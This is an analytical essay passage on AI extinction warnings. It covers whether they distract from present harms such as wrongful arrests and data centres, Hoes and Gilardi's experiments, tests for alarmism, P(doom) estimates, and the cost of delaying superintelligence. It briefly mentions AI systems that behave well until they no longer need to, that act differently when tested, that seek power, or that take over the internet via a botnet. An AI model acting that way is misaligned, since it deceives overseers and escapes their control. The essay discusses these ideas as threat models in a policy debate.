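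By December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's support for one of these proposals, without amendments that weaken it, would be much better evidence of sincerity than another essay.

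### The tobacco comparison

Kayser-Bril, who works for the Berlin organization AlgorithmWatch, compares the AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several cigarette companies met in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was dangerous. They decided to say that more research was needed rather than attack the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies now raise alarm about future harm instead of casting doubt on present harm. He writes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

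Kayser-Bril's main evidence comes from Europe. When European officials discussed the risks of AI before 2023, they meant things like discrimination and false information. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Moments later she praised the "voluntary rules" that companies had accepted in the United States. He says that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

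The speech does show a politician moving directly from talk of extinction to self-regulation. But the Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 included extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and they were added partly because of concern about future risks. The Commission made its main proposal to delay and loosen the Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and the reason it gave was to make European business more competitive.

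Kayser-Bril also points out that none of the executives who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in training paused. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but not of Altman and Amodei, who didn't sign it.

A more basic problem with the tobacco comparison is that cigarette companies denied a danger that independent scientists had found, while the heads of AI companies describe a danger that many independent scientists also fear. But when SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, was close to passing, the industry went back to the tobacco companies' strategy. The bill's opponents called the dangers speculative and said it was too early to legislate. Even Amodei's former argument, that governments should collect information until the risks became clearer, is fairly close to the tobacco executives' claim that more research was needed, though he had a better excuse because the evidence in 2024 was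 thin.

### Did the four ask for what the companies wanted?

Hawking asked for research on making AI safe, and AI companies willingly funded some of it. He and the head of DeepMind both endorsed the 2017 Asilomar principles, but those principles didn't protect any company from competition or from the law.

Rees wants an international body for AI like the one that inspects nuclear sites. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar agency for superintelligence that could inspect systems and require audits. Unlike OpenAI, Rees doesn't sell AI models, and his version would be part of a wider effort that includes biotechnology and fragile computer networks. No one, including OpenAI, has made much progress towards creating such a body.

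Bostrom's advice suits the companies best. He recommends moving quickly to AGI, and the pause he favours most is one the leading developer chooses for itself. Such self-regulation would leave the most important decision to a company with a great deal of money at stake. An executive could quote his paper against a ban, but it would be less useful against a law requiring outside testing, since he doesn't argue against tests.

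Tegmark has often opposed the companies on regulation. While OpenAI was telling European officials that general-purpose systems weren't high-risk, his institute was urging the officials to bring those systems under the AI Act. Since 2025 he has promoted a conditional ban on superintelligence, which would stop the companies from building the product their investors hope for. No leading AI company has endorsed it. The closest proposal from a company is Amodei's waiting periods, which would let developers continue once evaluators were satisfied. Tegmark would also make them wait for a broad scientific consensus and public support.

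## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Even if the warnings had no effect on AI sales or laws, they could still do harm by drawing attention away from the people AI already hurts, who need it more. The best experiments suggest that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about AI's present harms. There is less evidence on whether the warnings distract newspapers, donors and governments, and some of it supports the critics who say they do.

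### The charge

Google forced out the computer scientist Timnit Gebru in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models. In 2023 she, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues responded within days to Tegmark's letter calling for a pause. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, and listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. This was slightly unfair, because the letter did ask for ways to tell real media from synthetic, a proposal they supported.

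Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made the same complaint about Geoffrey Hinton when he left Google that May. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said talk of machines wiping us out was "distracting us from what's real on the ground", particularly the control a handful of corporations have over the technology. Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker was stunned that anyone could say this about harms that fall mostly on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs.

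Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna give the fullest list of harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list includes surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, software that helps employers underpay their staff, badly paid contractors who read traumatic material so that chatbots won't repeat it, and wrongful arrests. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police held Robert Williams for about 30 hours after a face recognition program wrongly matched him to a shoplifter.

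Bender and Hanna also wrote that language models can't reason. That claim looks weaker now than when they made it, but the harms they list don't depend on it. A face recognition program that can't reason can still lead police to arrest the wrong man.

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (September 2026), the journalist Natasha Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", among which she includes military AI and data centers. She finds it suspicious that the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown just as people of all parties were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru also criticized the companies, saying they were describing their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing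 faulty, unreliable systems".

Some of these critics suspect an ulterior motive for the warnings. Bender told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that companies might "get away with the data theft and exploitative practices for longer" if regulators worried about science fiction. Lennard says the effect is the same whatever the executives believe. In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Arvind Narayanan called the long-term concerns valid but said people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

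The attention critics refer to could be readers' concern, news coverage, or the time and money of governments and donors. A reader can worry about both extinction and wrongful arrests, but newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited staff. Talk of extinction could therefore draw officials away from work on present harms without making anyone less concerned about those harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation that reverses cause and effect: ChatGPT increased investment in AI, and the investment made more people worry about extinction.

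### Do readers worry less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

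Some participants read the headlines and opening text of five articles about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read the same for five articles about AI's immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table gives the difference in points between people who had read about extinction and people who had read nothing.

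| What people rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

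As expected, the headlines about extinction raised the rating for existential harm, by about 7 percent of the scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, enough that a few will seem to be confirmed by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. They found no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

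In that third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read. Hoes had no obvious wish to defend the warnings, since she called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

The experiments have important limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the results don't show what months of such headlines would do. Participants could also rate every danger highly, because they didn't have to divide a fixed number of points among them. The experiments compared people who read about extinction with people who read nothing, but the critics fear that a story about extinction will replace one about wrongful arrests. A fairer test would compare the people who read about extinction with those who read about immediate dangers.

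Hoes herself is cautious about this, telling the University of Zurich's news service that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise treat the experiments as evidence about individuals that does not settle questions about funding, regulation or the political agenda.

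### Does extinction crowd out other news?

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker suggested in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that news outlets looking for clicks are tempted to focus on distant disasters. She added that most people in the tech industry don't have to worry about a biased algorithm refusing them a job or a loan. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books contain "wonderful stories", which make superintelligence easy to talk about but don't show that it is the greatest risk.

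Such stories can reach a huge audience. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024. But these figures don't show whether the posts drew attention from present harms, because people might otherwise have read about something unrelated, such as football.

A larger share of coverage for extinction doesn't prove that it draws attention from present harms either. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten articles a month about AI's dangers, two on extinction and eight on present harms. After a famous researcher resigns, it publishes ten on each. The share about present harms has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, but readers now get ten such articles instead of eight. The critics would be right only if the newspaper would have published more than ten articles on present harms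 without the resignation.

At the end of 2023, an analyst working in AI governance used Google search data to check whether that spring's warnings about extinction had drawn attention from present harms. The analyst admitted to being closer to the side concerned with existential risk, and posted the results on a forum sympathetic to such work. Between the months before the warnings and the months after, search interest grew in 11 of 14 subjects, people and organizations connected with present harms. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), and searches about copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations.

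Interest in AI overall was growing too, so the analyst used a statistical model to separate the two effects. In the model, more interest in extinction went with slightly less interest in copyright and AI ethics. It also went with slightly more interest in Bender and in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and with no clear change in the other ten. The analyst called this weak evidence because the model fails if something else affected interest in both subjects at once, such as a Senate hearing that covered both. Searches also don't measure what newspapers print. Still, if the warnings had pushed present harms out of public attention in 2023, a drop should have been visible in these searches.

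Events in 2026 offer another rough test. By March people had largely stopped talking about the end of the world, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). American opinion turned against data centers at the same time, as the critics would predict, but new data centers near people's homes and rising electricity bills could also explain the change. Extinction returned to the news in September, which allows a better test of whether such talk weakens opposition. Most Americans were still worried about electricity rates that month.

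### Money and legislation

Grants to organizations that work on present harms grew after the warnings of 2023. The same forum post lists awards by the Ford Foundation, one of the main donors in this field. Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

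These organizations still have much less money than the ones that study catastrophe. Coefficient Giving has given Redwood Research $36 million, more than five times the total the post lists in grants from Ford and MacArthur, another large foundation, to three such groups between 2019 and 2023. But the critics also need to show that Gebru's institute would have received some of the money if nobody had worried about extinction. Coefficient Giving's donors might well have spent it on pandemics or farm animals instead.

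The clearest signs that talk of extinction draws governments' attention from present harms come from Britain. At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks were related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers reasonably explained that an international meeting should concentrate on dangers that cross borders, but civil rights groups still had to share one session.

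*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The paper adds that neither set of priorities fits poorer countries very well, and mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya from before chatbots existed.

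In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This gives critics a clear example of an institution dropping a present harm. But the government also wanted the institute to work on weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the last two are present harms too.

In the United States, political attention to extinction and to present harms has tended to rise and fall together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued at the height of the warnings, covered fraud, privacy, bias and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025, and his vice-president told a summit in Paris the next month that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The new administration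 showed as little interest in catastrophe as in bias, so the warnings are very unlikely to have caused it to neglect present harms.

Congress did pass a law that year against one of the harms on Bender and Hanna's list. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Four months later, California passed the first American law on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

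*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by Yudkowsky's institute, the investor Marc Andreessen and Gebru's institute. It argues that each text makes the future look largely settled and so narrows the policies that people consider. People who fear extinction, for instance, tend to favour centralized control by experts. The texts can show what each group wants, but not whether legislators listened. The paper also credits scholars of present harms with influencing the European Union's AI Act, so those scholars haven't been shut out of policymaking.

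### Can one set of rules serve both?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a philosopher and former academic director of the Cambridge centre that Rees founded, responds to a *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It asks why we shouldn't care about both, and about the connections between them.

Present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI can add to other existential risks without becoming superintelligent. For example, a country full of convincing false news would find it harder to respond to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. The paper describes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

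The two groups also want some of the same rules. Gebru and colleagues asked for companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to be accountable for what their products do. Tegmark's letter called for outside auditors and legal liability. An auditor with full access to a model could check both whether it discriminates against job applicants and whether it helps people make weapons. Noema's essay against the warnings argues that researchers can reduce existential risk by solving tangible present problems, without anyone having to make extinction a global priority.

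In 2026 several writers on the left tried to combine concern about extinction with concern about present harms. In Jacobin, Leigh Phillips wanted unions and government regulation to confront AI's dangers together, without treating the industry's whistleblowers as enemies. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders also took up both concerns, calling for a halt to new data centers in December 2025 and promising a bill to ban superintelligence nine months later.

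The critics can answer that somebody still has to decide what the auditors look for. AlgorithmWatch (2025), Kayser-Bril's organization, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that AGI gets "outsized attention" while existing models already need rules. California's law on frontier AI supports this complaint. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines these so narrowly that an arrest like Robert Williams's wouldn't count. Legislators could have written a wider definition that covered both kinds of harm. That would have required more inspectors and longer negotiations, and given the companies more to object to.

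## When does a warning become alarmism?

Tegmark's 90 percent estimate is alarmist because the evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim more than anyone can know when they say that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Most of what Hawking, Bostrom and Rees have said about AI is not alarmist. Reassurances can also go beyond the evidence, and several confident sceptics have already been wrong about how fast AI would improve.

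### Four tests

Alarmists tend to show one of four signs. They are more certain than the evidence allows. They keep changing their predicted dates. The American preacher William Miller, for example, expected the Second Coming by March 1844, and his followers then settled on October. They make claims that nothing could refute. Or they want a remedy far more drastic than the danger justifies.

Rees does best on these tests. He gave civilization even odds of surviving to a stated date, and he has bet money on a related forecast. He also wants remedies that would be useful even if AI never became dangerous, such as networks that keep working when one part fails. Hawking asked only for research, though he had no evidence that AI *would* take off on its own.

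Bostrom hedged his 2014 book heavily, and he hasn't had to postpone any predictions because progress has been faster than he expected. His warning is harder to refute, though, because if a dangerous AI might behave well until it no longer has to, good behaviour can't disprove it. Evidence against it could still come from researchers learning to read an AI's goals from its internal workings, or finding that AI systems behave the same whether or not they know they are being tested.

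Tegmark put the timeline at "decades, centuries or never" in 2017 but considered the matter urgent by 2023. The change was reasonable because he was responding to a surprising advance rather than a missed deadline. The problem is his 90 percent estimate, which depends on assumptions that nobody can check.

Yudkowsky and Soares are even more confident. Their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, so they don't have to show that superintelligence is possible or that it will come soon. They do have to show that its goals would be wrong, that it would seek power and that it would win. If these three premises are independent, someone who is 95 percent sure of all three must be about 98 percent sure of each (0.983 × 0.983 × 0.983 ≈ 0.95). Experts who have studied the subject for years disagree about all three.

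The two authors don't say when they expect extinction. They compare the outcome to an ice cube in hot water, which will certainly melt although nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Without a date, their prediction can't miss a deadline, but it is also hard to refute before someone builds a superintelligence. They want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms, with military force as a last resort. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced a team of "supergeniuses" to help. Such a drastic remedy would be proportionate if extinction were nearly certain, but at a 5 percent risk, one would have to compare it carefully with milder ones.

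The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes the book seriously without accepting its conclusion. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he writes that he put off reading the book, then finished it within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He still calls himself far too uncertain to persuade anybody of a particular position.

Some of the more specific warnings will soon face a test. Pinker pointed out in late November that the year in the title of "AI 2027" was about six weeks away. But no one dies in the story until mid-2030, and 2027 was only its authors' most likely year, with median estimates somewhat later. If in 2035 they are still predicting catastrophe three years away, they will have failed the test of moving dates.

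*Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable", but several of its examples are neither. On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The prediction has a date, although "could be capable of" makes it harder to disprove. Amodei also said in 2025 that AI could soon bring 20 percent unemployment. Sharp's other example, the fear that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, was specific and turned out to be wrong.

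### What does a probability of doom mean?

Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade is a judgment rather than a measurement. When a meteorologist forecasts a 10 percent chance of rain on hundreds of days, we can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them. We can't test Hubinger's estimate this way, because humanity can die out only once and nobody would be left to check.

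Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that when Anthropic's head of alignment science puts a number on AI existential risk, most people take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls putting numbers on this risk pseudo-scientific. Pinker objects that such figures only express moods as decimals. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduces an interview with Pinker that covers where these "precise-sounding estimates" come from.

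Pinker is right that estimates of the risk are falsely precise. Even Hinton, who thought 10 percent "not unreasonable", added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

But describing a risk in words can be worse than giving a number. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A probability of doom states how strongly someone believes in the danger, and a number at least lets other people see how much they disagree.

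Later events can also be evidence against a risk estimate. Suppose humanity has survived to 2036. A sceptic who had put the risk of extinction by then at 1 percent gave survival a 99 percent chance, and Hubinger gave it almost 90 percent, so the outcome favours the sceptic's estimate by only about 1.1 to 1. Someone who had been 95 percent sure of extinction gave survival just a 5 percent chance, so the outcome favours the sceptic's estimate over theirs by about 20 to 1. Among warnings that give a date, the most confident are therefore the easiest to refute.

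Forecasts of smaller disasters could be tested sooner. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause various losses, from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The systems estimated the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. If they predict the smaller losses well, we will have more reason to trust their forecasts of the larger ones.

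Supporters of such estimates also reply that nobody can decide what to do without one. A government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as if its probability were close to zero. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average. By the same arithmetic, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 means an expected 30 million deaths. People who disagree about whether the risk is 0.4 or 40 percent can therefore agree that it deserves some serious research.

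This kind of arithmetic can also be abused. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted everyone who might live in the future and concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. With stakes that large, almost any remedy looks proportionate to almost any risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls writing in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking the claim literally.

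Harford suggests that even an accurate number may not help. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast demand for computing power but never asked whether customers would want it in mainframes, laptops or games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was exactly 10 percent still wouldn't know whether to prepare for engineered viruses, cyberattacks or a gradual loss of control.

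### Disasters that didn't happen

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains how Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin ruled this out. They calculated that the heated air would always lose energy as X-rays faster than it gained energy from fusion. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", fell to about 1.6 at very high temperatures. That was uncomfortably close to 1, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such temperatures.

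The famous odds in this story are much less reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Arthur Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives a figure nine times smaller, one in three million. It also quotes a reply by the physicist Hans Bethe, who thought Buck had badly misread Compton and saw "no chance whatever" that a bomb could set the air on fire. Nautilus reports that Robert Oppenheimer seems to have lost his fear fairly quickly.

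Tegmark asks AI companies to copy Compton, and the part worth copying is the energy calculation. Teller's question wasn't alarmist, because he and his colleagues tried to answer it and accepted the answer.

The warnings about the year 2000 bug are harder to judge. The fault was real. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would have taken 2000 for 1900. In Sheffield, an uncorrected hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, very little went wrong, and many people decided that the bug had been a hoax. Italy and South Korea did much less to prepare than the United States and also had few problems, so much of the money probably went on faults that people could have fixed afterwards.

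There is stronger evidence that the warning about the ozone layer prevented a disaster. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from fridges and spray cans would destroy ozone, which protects us from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed a treaty to cut production of the gases. NASA researchers later simulated a world that kept making them, and it had lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065. People who remember the warning but not the treaty may think the scientists exaggerated.

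A disaster that people prevented can look like a false alarm, but if no disaster follows an effective remedy, that is hardly any evidence about whether the danger was real. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger has a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster if nobody acts and a 10 percent chance if people do. If nobody acts and nothing happens, the probability that the danger was real falls from 50 to about 9 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If people act and nothing happens, it falls only to about 47 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

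To argue that a prediction failed because people heeded the warning, the speaker has to show that somebody applied a remedy that could have worked, and that there is evidence of the danger apart from the warning itself. Ozone scientists can point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone hole and measurements of ozone-depleting gases, but OpenAI has nothing comparable for its warning about GPT-2.

If governments slow AI down and nobody dies, both sides will claim they were right. To prevent that, people who warn about AI could say now what they expect in each year that governments do nothing. Sceptics also have an unfair advantage when the warning is of extinction, because anyone alive to judge it lives in a world where it hasn't come true.

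### What would a year's delay cost?

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die every year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, waiting a year to build it would result in 60 million deaths, counting only people who are alive now. But if safety researchers used the year to lower the risk of extinction by *x*, waiting would also save 8 billion × *x* of these people on average. The two numbers are equal when *x* = 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points. Waiting would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk from 10 to 9 percent, but not if it reduced the risk only to 9.5 percent.

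How much a year's delay must reduce the risk of extinction from AI to be worthwhile depends on the assumptions. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, this threshold falls to 0.375 percentage points. If it could cure diseases but not ageing, it might give the people it saved another 10 years each, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If we then count years of life instead of lives, the threshold is about 0.19 points. If we count lives but include future people, and suppose that there will be ten times as many of them as there are people alive today, it is about 0.07 points. The threshold rises to 0.85 points if there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that something else, such as a nuclear war, will kill everyone and superintelligence would prevent it.

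Safety work usually gets harder as it goes on. Suppose the risk is 20 percent at first and each year of work removes a tenth of what is left. The first year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, the second by 1.8, the tenth by 0.77 and the eleventh by 0.70. If another year of waiting is worthwhile only when it lowers the risk by at least 0.75 points, then waiting is worthwhile for ten years.

Bostrom's 2026 model of the best time to launch superintelligence, in its basic version, recommends a delay of only eight months for the same case. His reasoning is very similar. In his model it pays to keep waiting as long as

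*rP* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

Here *P* is the current risk of extinction, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the much lower rate with it. The left side is how much the risk falls in a year. The right side is roughly the share of the population that a successful launch would have saved from dying that year.

The large difference comes mostly from the death rate. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and the same risk of dying every year, so *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 percent. That would mean 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure for actual deaths, 170,000 a day, comes to about 62 million a year. The table compares the best delay in his model with the delay the same formula gives for a death rate of 0.75 percent.

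| Risk at the start | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay at 2.5 percent | Best delay at 0.75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But for a delay of a few years, 0.75 percent is much closer to the truth than 2.5 percent. So on Bostrom's own terms, the case for waiting is considerably stronger than in his basic model.

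Bostrom's conclusions also depend on other assumptions. His best-known result, that a launch is worth a risk of up to 97 percent, comes from comparing 40 years of life without superintelligence with 1,400 years with it (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent (1 − 40/60). The forum version of his paper also includes a case in which the risk is 50 percent and safety work achieves nothing. In that case, the best choice under the basic model is to launch at once, but if people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before, the best choice is never to launch.

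Häggström says few people have influenced his views on AI more than Bostrom, but he finds Bostrom's analysis reckless. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and he objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss asking them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing the whole family in the back. Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient facing surgery is better in one respect, because the patient has far more to gain than five minutes. But the patient decides for himself, while a few AI companies would be deciding for everybody.

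Bostrom replied to critics that counting only existing people may be one part of a fuller ethics, so it is worth studying separately. When a reader said the paper shouldn't guide society's decisions, he answered that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about foreigners or people in the distant future. That is true, but it doesn't show that governments should take such a narrow view.

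### The costs of alarm and of complacency

Pinker argues that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety", and that adding exotic dangers makes people take climate change and nuclear war less seriously. The experiments on readers give little support to that effect, but governments do have limited time. He also fears fatalism, and in *Enlightenment Now* he cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people should therefore look after themselves and those they love. The survey doesn't show that the expectation made them selfish, since gloomy people may be more likely to agree with both statements.

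Some people do react this way. *Dispatches from the present*, in *The Point*, describes a friend of the writer who was considering not saving for retirement, and *The Spectator* mentions people who see no point in having children. This is a poor response even to a frightening estimate, because someone who expects a 10 percent chance of extinction will most likely still need a pension.

*Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply to Pinker, accepts his advice to treat dangers as problems to be solved, but points out that people have to be concerned about a problem before they will work on it. The ozone treaty is a good example. Pinker's argument is a stronger objection to telling people they are doomed than to telling them what they could do.

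Michael Lind is more worried about bad laws. He thinks that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI, and that politicians should regulate its uses in medicine, commerce or defence separately instead of treating it as a single technology. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, as agreeing, but in the post he quotes, she says that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws". Lind's approach is reasonable for most of the harm AI does, since courts can punish a company and compensate its victims. It wouldn't help with extinction, because there would be no courts left to do either.

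Bostrom lists further ways in which alarm could do harm. Badly written rules could produce "safety theater", which keeps companies busy with paperwork without reducing any real danger. The authorities needed to enforce a pause might gain dangerous powers, and some campaigners could turn to violence. He adds that alarm could also help, because governments that refuse to pause AI may fund more safety research as a compromise.

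The tests for alarmism can be applied to reassurance too. Jerry Kaplan's "complete and absolute nonsense" sounds as certain as anything Yudkowsky says. Sceptics can also keep revising their predictions, by naming something AI can't do and picking a harder task each time it succeeds. Alexander accuses Pinker of roughly this, citing doubts about further progress that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 and that newer models soon proved wrong. Pinker could answer that being wrong about AI's abilities doesn't make him wrong about its goals. But he relies on people noticing a dangerous system and stopping it, and they will have less time to do that if AI improves faster than he expected.

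A remedy needs more evidence the more harm it would do if the warning were false. If governments require outside tests of powerful models and the danger is imaginary, companies will have lost some money and a few months. If governments ban superintelligence for 20 years and it would have been safe, well over a billion people whom it could have saved may die. Doing nothing causes no such harm if the sceptics are right, but if they are wrong, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.
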